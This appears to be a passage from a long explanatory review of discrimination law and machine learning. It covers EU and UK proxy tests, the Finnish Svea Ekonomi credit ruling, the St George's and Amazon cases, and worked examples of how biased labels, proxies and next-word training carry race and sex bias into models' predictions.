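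A feature can affect a model's output without being linked closely enough to a protected attribute for its use to count as direct discrimination. All 23 people in the dataset who were born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept this as an inextricable link, partly because the group is so small and partly because of *Jyske Finans*. They argue that the case law requires a deterministic link, and that a statistical pattern alone does not establish one. Someone listed as a wife would have been listed as a husband if she were a man, but it is far from clear that someone born in Laos would have been born in another country if they were of another race.

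Features that each reveal little about a protected attribute may reveal it in combination. If a school admitted only boys until a certain year, having attended it reveals little about the sex of a recent graduate, but combined with an age above some limit, it identifies men with certainty. A trained model can combine features like this without its developer noticing. Courts have not yet said how complicated a combination they will consider.

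For proxy use, the feature must have significantly influenced the result, but it need not be the main cause. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job if she had not been a woman. The tribunal rejected the claim because the reason for the dismissal was the breakdown of the relationship, and her sex was only part of the background.

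Weerts and colleagues warn developers not to treat the two tests as proof of compliance. The tests leave out discrimination through a decision-maker's reasons, the part of Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth's argument that would apply to the most models. All three wrote the paper with Weerts, and the four say they left this out because judges decide such cases intuitively and have produced no clear test that could be applied to a machine.

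### Legitimate differences and estimation errors

Sargeant and Magnusson analyse UK law from a statistical perspective. They object that researchers often treat any gap between groups as discrimination, although the law sometimes accepts a gap that reflects a real difference. They distinguish real differences from those that a model introduces by mistake.

They assume that a true data-generating process lies behind the data. In lending, this would be whatever actually determines how likely each person is to default. A model estimates that probability from the features it has, and its error for a given applicant is

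*ε* = *p̂*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x*ᵗʳᵘᵉ)

where *y* is the outcome, *p̂* the model's estimate from the recorded features *x*, and *p* the true probability given everything that bears on the outcome. If an applicant's true risk of default is 8% and the model estimates 11%, the error is three percentage points.

Sargeant and Magnusson then ask which features are legitimate, meaning that they would belong in the true process and the law permits their use. In lending, income and debts are legitimate, but hair length is not, even if it correlates with repayment in the data, because it has no plausible effect on repayment. A feature can be legitimate in one setting and not in another. A postcode helps predict flood risk, for example, but should have no bearing on whether a student deserves a university place.

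Their proposed standard, conditional estimation parity, is

E[*ε* | *z*, *x*ₗ] = E[*ε* | *x*ₗ]

where *z* is the protected attribute and *x*ₗ stands for the legitimate features. Among people with the same legitimate features, the average error should be the same for every group.

Suppose that among people with the same income and debts, 8% of men and 6% of women default. A model that predicts 8% for both sexes treats them equally but violates estimation parity, because it overestimates women's risk by two percentage points. A model that predicts 8% for men and 6% for women satisfies estimation parity.

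The second model could still be unlawful. If it gets its correct answers by using sex, and the lender charges men more as a result, a man can claim direct discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson recognise that the law on direct discrimination prohibits some distinctions even when they are accurate. Estimation parity is therefore more useful for indirect discrimination, where a lender has to justify a disparity and can try to show that it reflects real differences in risk.

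The standard is also hard to apply, since nobody can observe an applicant's true probability of default. Sargeant and Magnusson reply that courts already reason about something similar when they ask whether a difference in treatment was justified. The formula can therefore help organise a legal argument, but a developer cannot use it to compute the answer.

### The Finnish credit case

Sargeant and Magnusson apply their account to a real decision from Finland, whose discrimination law resembles Britain's. A lender refused a man credit for an online purchase. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, identifies the lender as Svea Ekonomi and the ruling as decision 216/2017 of the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, dated 21 March 2018.

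The lender's scoring system gave applicants points for their gender, age, first language and place of residence, based on population statistics on how common bad credit records were in different groups. The lender did not ask about applicants' income. Women scored higher than men, and Swedish speakers scored higher than Finnish speakers. The man would have received the credit if he had been a woman.

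*Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the tribunal ruled this was direct multiple discrimination, meaning on several grounds at once. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a €100,000 fine if the lender did not comply.

The lender had argued that the law required it to assess creditworthiness and that its method was proportionate. The tribunal accepted the aim, but held that assessing creditworthiness means examining the applicant's own credit history, income and assets. A lender could not rely solely on statistics about how other people behaved. The tribunal rejected each of the four factors on somewhat different grounds:

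- EU law already prohibited gender as an actuarial factor in financial services.
- First language in effect divided applicants along ethnic lines, without a compelling justification.
- The lender had no evidence that an area's general statistics showed whether a particular resident could repay.
- Age might have been acceptable for young applicants with short credit histories, but the lender had not used it that way.

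Sargeant and Magnusson read the gap between Finnish and Swedish speakers as a failure of estimation parity. They have no independent measure of the true risks, so they infer this from the tribunal's view that there was no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the two groups.

A British court would have handled parts of the case differently. If it had found that the lender refused the man because of his sex, it would not have asked whether the method was proportionate. Language and place of residence are not among the nine attributes that the Equality Act protects, so a claimant would have had to connect them to race.

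The lender's country manager objected to any outside body defining credit criteria and said the decision affected the whole industry, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, has cited the decision in guidance to banks, and holds them responsible for their credit decisions even when they buy the scores from another company.

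### Whether an imperfect proxy is enough

Svea Ekonomi put protected attributes directly into its formula, so the tribunal did not have to classify a proxy that a model had learned. One objection to calling such a proxy direct discrimination is that indirect discrimination law exists for criteria that only tend to disadvantage a group. If relying on any learned correlation with race counted as direct discrimination, an insurer could lose the chance to justify using postcodes to price flood cover.

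Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues make a version of this objection in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2026). They consider lending software that hides a prediction from the loan officer when the model is too uncertain about it. Applicants from groups with little data would lose the model's help more often, but they conclude that this is probably not direct discrimination. Their reason is that uncertainty also depends on data quality and how well the model fits, so it does not correspond exactly to any protected attribute. They accept in principle that a model's reliance on closer proxies could be direct discrimination, and describe the question as open.

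One reply is that EU law does not always demand an exact match. Parviainen suggests that courts look at two proportions: the share of the people who lose out who belong to the protected group, and the share of that group the criterion shuts out. The closer either is to 100%, the stronger the case for direct discrimination. One audit found that a CV-screening model favoured applicants who were named Jared or had played lacrosse at high school. Preferring Jareds shuts out almost all women, so Parviainen would call it direct sex discrimination, even though it also shuts out most men. Preferring lacrosse players would probably not qualify, since some women play lacrosse. On this view, a few more proxies would count as direct discrimination in the EU, but a British court that insisted on exact correspondence would reject even the Jared example, because nearly half of the people who lose out are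 men.

A broader argument is that the reasons for a decision can make it direct discrimination even when it relies on an imperfect proxy. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company placed its meters out of reach on high poles in a mainly Roma district, saying that residents tampered with them. The claimant ran a shop there and was not Roma, so living or working in the district was an imperfect proxy for ethnicity. The Court of Justice nevertheless said that there would be direct discrimination if ethnic origin "determined the decision to impose the treatment", and left the national court to decide whether it had.

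Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, also base the distinction on the discriminator's reasons. They argue that discrimination is direct when the discriminator regards someone's protected attribute as a factor in favour of treating that person badly. They reject both intent and the neutral wording of a rule as the test.

A trained model is hard to fit into that definition because it does not regard anything as a reason. The managers whose decisions trained it may have done so, but they are not making the new decision. Kelly-Lyth answers that an employer can be liable whatever anyone was thinking. If a paper form deducted five points for attending a girls' school, the employer would be liable, and using software instead should make no difference. But attending a girls' school is a nearly perfect proxy for sex, so the example does not establish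 that an employer is liable for a looser proxy when no current decision-maker has a discriminatory reason. To hold the employer liable in that case, a court would have to accept that the bias of past decision-makers can become part of the employer's reason through training.

Courts would also have to distinguish bias from real differences in performance. Kelly-Lyth describes a model that favours slow speech and active verbs because both predict high sales. If these traits predict sales only because clients prefer dealing with men, the model is in effect predicting who is a man, and EU law does not let employers discriminate to satisfy clients. If slow speech makes explanations clearer, favouring it could be legitimate. Kelly-Lyth concedes that the boundary is blurred, but points out that it was already blurred for human decisions, whose true reasons are usually harder to uncover.

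The argument from reasons matters most for language models. Parviainen notes that when a large language model screens CVs, it may be impossible to identify the proxies it relies on, in which case a court cannot ask whether they are inextricably linked to a protected attribute. A claimant would then need another way to show that a protected attribute determined the result. If the model was trained on the employer's own past decisions, the obvious place to look is the training data, which an expert can examine directly, unlike a manager's mind.

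## Tracing discrimination from training labels into a model's predictions

A model can discriminate by race even when its training works as intended. Under the quadratic loss, the best prediction for an applicant is the average label of past applicants with the same features. If race influenced the past decisions used as labels, it can influence that average too.

### The best fit is an average of past decisions

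Suppose four past applicants had identical features, and clerks charged three of them 6% and the fourth 8%. The model must therefore predict the same rate for all four. Predicting either 6% or 7% gives an average loss of 1. The loss is lowest, at 0.75, when the model predicts 6.5%, the average of the four rates.

The same holds for any group of people who share the features *x*. If the model predicts the rate *c* for all of them, its average loss is

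E[(*y* − *c*)² | *x*] = Var(*y* | *x*) + (E[*y* | *x*] − *c*)²

where E[*y* | *x*] is the group's average label and Var(*y* | *x*) measures how widely the labels spread around it. The prediction *c* appears only in the second term, which is zero when *c* equals the average. If the labels are yes-or-no decisions coded as 1 and 0, the average is the share of applicants approved.

In *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, Grabowicz and colleagues split each tainted label into two parts, *y* = *u* + *h*(*z*). Here *u* is the rate a fair clerk would have set, and *h*(*z*) is what the actual clerk added or took off because of race. The best prediction splits the same way:

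E[*y* | *x*] = E[*u* | *x*] + E[*h*(*z*) | *x*]

The second term is the average racial surcharge or discount among people with those features. If race is one of the features, the model reproduces the surcharge in full. Otherwise it reproduces the part that can be predicted from the other features. Fitting this term lowers the loss, just as fitting the fair term does. Training on more of the same clerks' decisions would only bring the model closer to this average.

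Averaging can also change who is discriminated against. Suppose half the clerks are fair and the other half charge non-White applicants one extra point. A non-White applicant has an even chance of getting a fair clerk, but a model trained on all the decisions, with race as an input, charges every non-White applicant an extra half point.

A small bias can become a large one when a lender turns the average into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose that among applicants with the same finances, clerks approved 55% of White applicants and 45% of non-White applicants. The model would output 0.55 for the White applicants and 0.45 for the non-White applicants. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, it will accept all of these White applicants and none of the non-White ones.

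### Dropping race from the loan data

In the loan example of Grabowicz and colleagues, discriminating clerks set the rate *y* = *β*₀ − *x*₁ − *z*, where *x*₁ is relative salary. Let *z* be +1 for White applicants and −1 for non-White applicants, so the clerks charge non-White applicants two points more than White applicants with the same salary. Suppose the two groups are equal in size. Let *x*₂ be +1 for a wealthy postcode and −1 for a poor one, and suppose it matches *z* for 90% of each group. The correlation between postcode and race is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Salary is unrelated to both.

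A model that receives salary, postcode and race fits the clerks' rule exactly and gives postcode no weight. If the developer deletes race, the best prediction becomes the average past rate for people with a given salary and postcode. In a wealthy postcode, 90% of applicants are White, so the average value of *z* is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. In a poor postcode it is −0.8. The best fit is therefore

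*ŷ* = *β*₀ − *x*₁ − 0.8*x*₂

The clerks never looked at postcodes, but the model charges people in poor postcodes 1.6 points more than people in wealthy ones. Grabowicz and colleagues use the term "induced discrimination" for this change in a feature's influence.

For applicants whose salary would earn them a fair rate of 7%, the results are:

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Clerks' rate | Rate from the model without race |
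|---|---|---|---|
| White, wealthy postcode | 45% | 6% | 6.2% |
| White, poor postcode | 5% | 6% | 7.8% |
| Non-White, poor postcode | 45% | 8% | 7.8% |
| Non-White, wealthy postcode | 5% | 8% | 6.2% |

On average, White applicants now pay 6.36% and non-White applicants 7.64%. Deleting race has reduced the gap from 2 points to 1.28. Most non-White applicants pay only 0.2 points less than before, while the few in wealthy postcodes pay 1.8 points less. White applicants in poor postcodes pay 1.8 points more than the clerks charged them, and 0.8 more than the fair rate, because most of their neighbours belong to the group the clerks overcharged.

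Statisticians know this effect as omitted-variable bias. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) derives it for a salary model, *y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + *βs* + *e*, where *x* is a legitimate feature such as education, *s* is ethnicity and *e* is random noise. If the developer leaves out *s*, the weight on *x* tends towards

*b*₁ + *β* × Cov(*x*, *s*) / Var(*x*)

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far *x* and *s* vary together. In the loan example, postcode starts with a weight of 0, the weight on race is −1, the covariance is 0.8 and the variance is 1. The formula gives −0.8.

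The same formula shows that a legitimate feature can absorb the effect of race. Suppose the lender has no postcodes, but salary has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with race. Deleting race then moves the weight on salary from −1 to −1.3. Someone whose salary is one unit below average pays 1.3 points above the base rate, although only one of those points reflects salary. Deleting salary as well would discard a relevant feature. *Fairness-aware machine learning* notes that developers can avoid the distortion by including the sensitive attribute during training and removing its component afterwards. Some repairs build on this idea.

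### Why ordinary validation rewards discrimination

Developers usually choose between models by validation, which means holding back some rows of the data during training, then measuring each model's loss on them. If the clerks discriminated throughout, the held-back rows reflect that discrimination as much as the rest do.

*Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* describes this as a shift between two sets of data, one in which people discriminated and one in which they did not:

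*P*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ(*y* | *x*, *z*) ≠ *P*ₜₑₛₜ(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The applicants may be the same in both. What differs is the decision that a person with given features and a given race receives. Statisticians call this a concept shift. Grabowicz and colleagues propose scoring a model by its loss on the fair data even though it trained on the tainted data. The two ways of scoring put the three loan rules in opposite orders:

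| Rule | Racial gap, in points | Loss on the clerks' rates | Loss on fair rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *β*₀ − *x*₁ − *z* (trained with race) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| *β*₀ − *x*₁ − 0.8*x*₂ (trained without race) | 1.28 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| *β*₀ − *x*₁ (fair) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The loss of 0.36 comes mostly from the 10% of applicants whose postcode does not match their race. The model's prediction differs from the clerks' rate by 1.8 points for them and by 0.2 points for everyone else, so the average squared error is 0.1 × 1.8² + 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.36. Random variation in real rates would add the same amount to all three losses, so their order would not change.

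If the correlation between postcode and race is *r*, the model trained without race has a validation loss of 1 − *r*² on the clerks' rates and a loss of *r*² on the fair rates. A better proxy therefore lowers the validation loss by exactly as much as it raises the loss on the fair rates, which is the one that matters. If postcode matched race for 95% of applicants, *r* would be 0.9, the validation loss would fall to 0.19 and the racial gap would widen to 1.62 points.

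Few lenders have fair labels to test against, but medical researchers sometimes do, because they can pay for a second, more careful set. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) compares two sets of labels for software that outlines structures in medical images. The cheaper "silver-standard" labels were systematically biased, so testing the software against them misrepresented the disparities measured with the "gold-standard" labels. The paper calls this the "Biased Ruler" effect.

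Software can also help find suspect labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) starts from test cases that a model is known to have got wrong and estimates which training examples contributed most to those errors. A developer can then check the labels of those examples. But in the loan data, the model trained with race makes no errors by the clerks' standard, so the search would have nothing to start from.

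### St George's Hospital Medical School

The admissions program at St George's medical school in London reproduced the bias of the school's staff. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, found reading applications slow and hoped a program would make selection faster and more consistent. He studied how he and his colleagues chose whom to interview and wrote a program to do the same. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* quotes him as aiming to imitate "the behavior of the human assessors".

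Franglen adjusted the program by hand, while modern training software adjusts weights automatically, but in both cases success means agreeing with past decisions. In 1979 the school had both the program and the human selectors screen applications, and the two agreed 90 to 95% of the time. Administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the selectors, and by 1982 it was screening every applicant. The test could not have revealed a bias that the program shared with the selectors.

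The application form did not ask about race, but the program classified applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from their names and places of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name alone could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average. During an internal review, some staff noticed that the program used names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that these rules came from earlier admissions data and would have only a marginal effect.

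In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr A. Burke and Dr J. Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race discrimination law at the time. The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988, and four days later an education minister told the House of Commons that the school accepted them (Hansard, 1988). According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

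The editorial adds that 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Anyone comparing the two student bodies would probably have suspected Westminster of discriminating, not St George's. Investigators could prove the bias at St George's because the program applied it through written rules that assigned points, whereas the human selectors had left no such record.

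### How weak proxies combine

St George's used two strong clues to ethnic origin, but a model with hundreds of features can infer race as well from many weak ones. Suppose each feature matches an applicant's race only 60% of the time, a correlation of just 0.2, and the features' errors are independent within each racial group. A majority vote of 25 such features will match the applicant's race about 85% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%. A model that used the 101-feature vote in place of postcode would restore about 1.84 points of the original two-point gap.

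Real features overlap, so each new one adds less than in this calculation, but together they still reveal more than one alone. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) searched for proxies for race in a model trained on data about communities and crime. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single input most closely associated with race had an association of 0.73, while a combination of 58 of the 90 inputs had an association of 0.85. Setting any one input aside made little difference, because the others yielded proxies nearly as strong. An auditor who checks features one at a time would therefore underestimate what the model can infer about race.

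Free text contains even more information. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, each of which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then deliberately biased them by adding an average of *b* points to men's scores and subtracting *b* points from women's. They varied *b* from 0 to 2.5.

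They turned résumés, essays, transcripts and recommendation letters into features using embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. They left out the field that recorded gender, but a model could still recover gender from the embeddings. Given a random man and a random woman, it correctly told which was which 99.6% of the time. This is not very surprising, since the letters contained names and pronouns, but the paper also reports that embeddings can encode gender after such explicit markers are removed.

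Isley and colleagues then calculated how much bias a model would inherit. They used a language model to produce a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and similar cues. If the taint depends only on gender, the inherited difference between the two versions' predicted scores is

2*b* × (*π*ₘ − *π*_f)

where *π*ₘ is the average probability, judged from the embeddings, that the male version comes from a man, and *π*_f is the same probability for the female version. The measured difference in probability was 0.91. With *b* equal to 1, the labels favour men by two points and the model inherits about 1.8 of them. In the experiments the bias of the trained models broadly followed this prediction.

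The loan example follows the same formula. The clerks' rates differ by 2 points between the races, and the probability of being White is 0.1 in the poor postcode and 0.9 in the wealthy one, a difference of 0.8. Multiplying 2 by 0.8 gives the 1.6-point gap between the two postcodes.

### Accurate labels with relevant features missing

A model can also depend on race even when nobody discriminated in setting the labels. Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker uses a group's average in place of missing information about an individual. The Stanford AI Lab's bank, which knew only its customers' sex, is an extreme case.

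In a less extreme example, a fair rate would be *β*₀ − *x*₁ − *s*, where *s* stands for an applicant's savings, but the lender has no record of savings. Among applicants with the same salary, *s* averages 0.5 for White applicants and −0.5 for non-White ones, perhaps because of past discrimination in housing and pay. With race as an input, the best fit is *β*₀ − *x*₁ − 0.5*z*. A non-White applicant then pays one point more than a White applicant with the same salary, even if their savings are the same.

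If the lender starts recording savings, the best fit gives race no weight. But in the clerks' tainted labels, the surcharge depends on race itself, so race keeps its full weight no matter how many other facts the lender records. A better validation score for the model that uses race means better prediction only if the labels are accurate, and that advantage lasts only until the lender has the missing feature. The advantage does not make using race lawful, as the pension and insurance cases on sex showed, but a developer with accurate labels who wants both accuracy and equal treatment can look for better features.

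Isley and colleagues saw signs of this effect in their admissions data. Before they added any bias to the scores, the model based on embeddings rated the female versions of applications 0.64 points higher than the male ones (margin of error 0.56). They suggest that the embeddings missed something relevant that correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a proxy for it. Models with a broader set of features, including information about past students' performance, showed almost no bias.

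A developer could add relevant features and see whether the weight on race disappears, but this test is rarely conclusive. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that nobody can measure everything relevant to a decision, and that most of what goes unmeasured probably correlates at least weakly with protected attributes. Some weight on race may therefore remain even if the labels contain no discrimination. Adding features can also hide discrimination. If clerks used postcode to disadvantage non-White applicants, an analyst who compares only people in the same postcode will miss it. But leaving postcode out could exaggerate the discrimination if postcode also carries legitimate information.

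The two causes are hard to separate in criminal justice data. In *On the Direction of Discrimination*, Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018) trained a model on data from 5,278 people in a Florida county to predict whether each would be arrested within two years of release. They gave it age, sex, charge severity, number of prior offences and length of stay in custody, but not race. The average predicted risk was 0.543 for African Americans and 0.438 for White people. They explain that minimising loss can produce such a gap when a protected attribute helps prediction and the model can infer it from other features.

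The gap might reflect real differences in reoffending that race-related circumstances help to predict. However, the label records arrests, which also depend on where the police look for crime. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that policing tends to target poorer neighbourhoods and so biases crime data against Black Americans. The count of prior offences, one of the features that contributed most to the gap, may be biased in the same way. The dataset alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

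A label can be accurate and still be the wrong thing to predict. Isley and colleagues cite an algorithm that predicted patients' future health spending as a measure of how much care they would need. On average, White patients spend more than equally sick Black patients. Even if the spending records contained no mistakes, a model that predicted spending perfectly would have underestimated the needs of Black patients.

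### Skewed selection of the data

Tainted labels are a different problem from training data that contain too few members of a minority, which people often blame for biased models. In the second case, the mix of groups in training differs from the mix in use, which Grabowicz and colleagues write as *P*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ(*z*) ≠ *P*ₜₑₛₜ(*z*), but the labels for people of each kind may still be fair.

In the loan example, having few non-White applicants in the training data would do little harm. If only 5% of the rows were for non-White applicants and all the rates were fair, the best fit would still be *β*₀ − *x*₁, because the same rule would apply to everyone. If the rates were tainted, raising the share from 5% to 50% would not remove the surcharge. Representation matters more when features relate to outcomes differently in different groups. A lender might find that irregular income predicts missed payments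 among most applicants but not among seasonal workers from one community. A model fitted mainly to the majority would then make inaccurate predictions for that community, and collecting more of its records or giving them more weight could help.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compared the effects of underrepresentation and biased labels on seven datasets, on subjects such as income, credit, crime and medical images. The experimenters removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. Separately, they changed a share of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They also varied how well the remaining features served as proxies for group membership, and they kept the test data free of the biases they had added. Underrepresentation led to less discrimination than people usually assume, while biased labels combined with proxies were far more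 damaging.

This is strong evidence against treating a balanced dataset as safe, although the experimenters assumed the original labels were correct, and those labels include arrests. The study of medical images also found that biased labels amplified a model's bias, even though the training data was balanced by age group.

Selection can also hide outcomes. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how someone performs only after hiring them. If biased staff made those decisions, even accurate records of repayment or performance cover only the people they approved or hired. A developer can reweight the groups that appear in the records, but cannot recover the missing outcomes of rejected applicants.

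### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of a biased hiring model could involve any of these problems. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported it for Reuters, citing five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, an Amazon team of about a dozen in Edinburgh built software that rated job candidates from one to five stars. They created 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men.

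By 2015 Amazon had realised that the software was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as programming in various languages. According to one source, it favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

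Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but Dastin's sources said the models might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. As the 58-input proxy for race suggests, removing a handful of the 50,000 terms leaves many others that correlate with gender. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the gender bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and produced almost random results.

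The usual explanation is that Amazon had preferred men and the models copied that preference. Isley and colleagues suggest another explanation, that if the data left out job-relevant features correlated with gender, the models could have used words such as "women's" as proxies for those features, even if the past decisions were fair. Selection is a third possibility, since the résumés came mostly from men. Reuters did not report exactly what the models had to predict, so we cannot tell from its account which explanation is right. A developer would need to know in order to choose a fix, since fairer labels would not supply a missing feature and adding more women's résumés would not correct biased decisions about them.

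The tool's effect on real candidates is also unclear. Amazon said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate anyone, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone.

### What a fairness condition adds to training

Unconstrained training has a single goal. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, write the alternative as a problem with a goal and a condition:

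minimise *L*(*θ*) subject to *U*(*θ*) ≤ *r*

where *θ* stands for the model's weights, *L* is its average loss, *U* is some measure of unfairness and *r* is the most unfairness the developer will accept. Unconstrained training leaves out everything after "subject to". No amount of discrimination can then rule out a model that has the lowest loss.

In the loan example, if the rules have the form *β*₀ − *x*₁ − *cx*₂ and *U* is the racial gap in average rates, then the gap is 1.6*c* and the loss on the clerks' rates is 1 − 1.6*c* + *c*². With no limit on the gap, the loss is lowest at *c* = 0.8, which gives a gap of 1.28 and a loss of 0.36, as before. If the developer limits the gap to 0.8, the best choice is *c* = 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.45. If the limit is zero, *c* must be zero and the loss is 1.

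As the limit tightens, the model loses accuracy only at predicting what discriminating clerks would charge. Its loss on fair rates is *c*², which falls from 0.64 to 0.25 and then to zero. Panero and colleagues note that researchers have widely documented a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but these figures only resemble one. If the labels had been accurate records of repayment, the loss of accuracy could have been real.

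The result depends on what *U* measures. If the developer requires only that race have no direct effect, the rule that charges by postcode passes. If predictions must be equally accurate for both races, even the clerks' rule passes, because it matches the biased labels perfectly for everyone. Most fairness conditions implicitly assume that the training data is accurate, according to *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*. It cites Blum and Stangl (2019), who showed that when labels are biased, several common conditions can fail to correct the bias and can make predictions worse for most subgroups. Requiring equal average rates does not rely on the labels, but if salaries differed by race, it would also remove the differences that came from salary.

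Developers often turn the condition into a penalty and minimise *L* + *λU*, where a larger *λ* penalises unfairness more heavily. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains that for neural networks, finding a suitable penalty takes trial and error and may not produce a model that meets the requirement. The usual guarantees about performance on new data cover the sum of the loss and the penalty, so a model can score well overall and still exceed the limit on unfairness. Developers also compute *U* from a sample. If only a few dozen of the applicants in it are non-White, a gap that looks acceptable in training may be much wider among the next thousand applicants.

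## Tracing prejudice from training text into a language model's answers

When a lender trains a model on its clerks' decisions, the labels are judgments about applicants. A language model's labels are words, and most of the text it learns from contains no such judgments. The model can still learn to treat people differently by race or sex, because people write differently about different groups.

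### Learning which word comes next

At each point in the training text, the model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that follows, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss.

Suppose that sentences beginning "The engineer said that" continue with "he" 70% of the time and with "she" 30% of the time. If the model gives "he" the probability *q* and "she" the rest, its average loss is

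*L*(*q*) = −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

With natural logarithms, this is 0.69 when *q* is 0.5, 0.61 when *q* is 0.7 and 0.76 when *q* is 0.9. The lowest point is exactly 0.7, the share in the text. The same holds for any number of possible words:

−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*) = *H*(*p*) + *D*(*p* ‖ *q*)

Here *p*(*w*) is how often the word *w* follows in the text. *H*(*p*) depends only on the text, so training can reduce only *D*(*p* ‖ *q*), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the text and is zero when they match. Training therefore penalises a model for treating the two pronouns as equally likely, just as it does for getting grammar or the capital of France wrong.

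*Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (2022) reviews evidence that in ordinary writing, words for women appear more often near words about nursing, and words for men near words about doctors. African American names appear near negative words more often than European American names do. Researchers have found many of the same patterns in children's books and television programmes.

Software still has to turn the model's probabilities into text. If it draws each word at random according to those probabilities, the engineer will be "he" 70% of the time. If it always picks the most likely word, the engineer will always be "he". Developers can choose a point in between with a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of "he" rises to 84%. A lender's approval threshold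 can exaggerate a small difference in the same way.

### From an association to a decision

An employer might give a language model a job description and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model's "yes" or "no" is again a next word, and the probability of each depends on everything in the prompt. If words that signal an applicant's race make "yes" less likely, race has affected the decision, even though the model has no separate step for identifying race. The same applies when the model gives a score out of ten, an interest rate or a criminal sentence.

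The signal can be an explicit label, a name, a dialect or some detail that remains after the employer removes the name. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) compared several of these in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in names and titles, pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

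A follow-up with 300 résumés and four models measured the effect of the name, title and pronouns separately from that of the descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models for the ordinary role, but in only one for the senior role. Male-coded descriptions raised it in all four models for both roles. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was large enough to detect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, so deleting names and pronouns would have left much of the gap in place.

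However, the descriptions are weaker evidence of sex discrimination than the names. One pair contrasted a "technical lead" with a "people manager", and a recruiter might expect the technical lead to earn more, whoever holds the job. A model that assigns higher salaries to phrases like "technical lead" uses a criterion that may favour men, but it does not necessarily treat the phrase as a sign of sex.

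### Dialect as a signal of race

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a linguistics experiment in which people hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. The researchers gave language models 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and translations of them into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race.

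The models then had to continue a sentence such as "a person who says *t* tends to be", where *t* is the tweet. For each of a list of adjectives *x*, the researchers compared the probabilities in the two dialects, using a ratio of the form

log [*P*(*x* | African American English) / *P*(*x* | standard English)]

averaged over the tweets. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the first version and 0.001 after the second, the value is 0.69. A value of zero would mean that dialect made no difference. The researchers also used unpaired tweets, which differ in topic as well as dialect, with broadly similar results.

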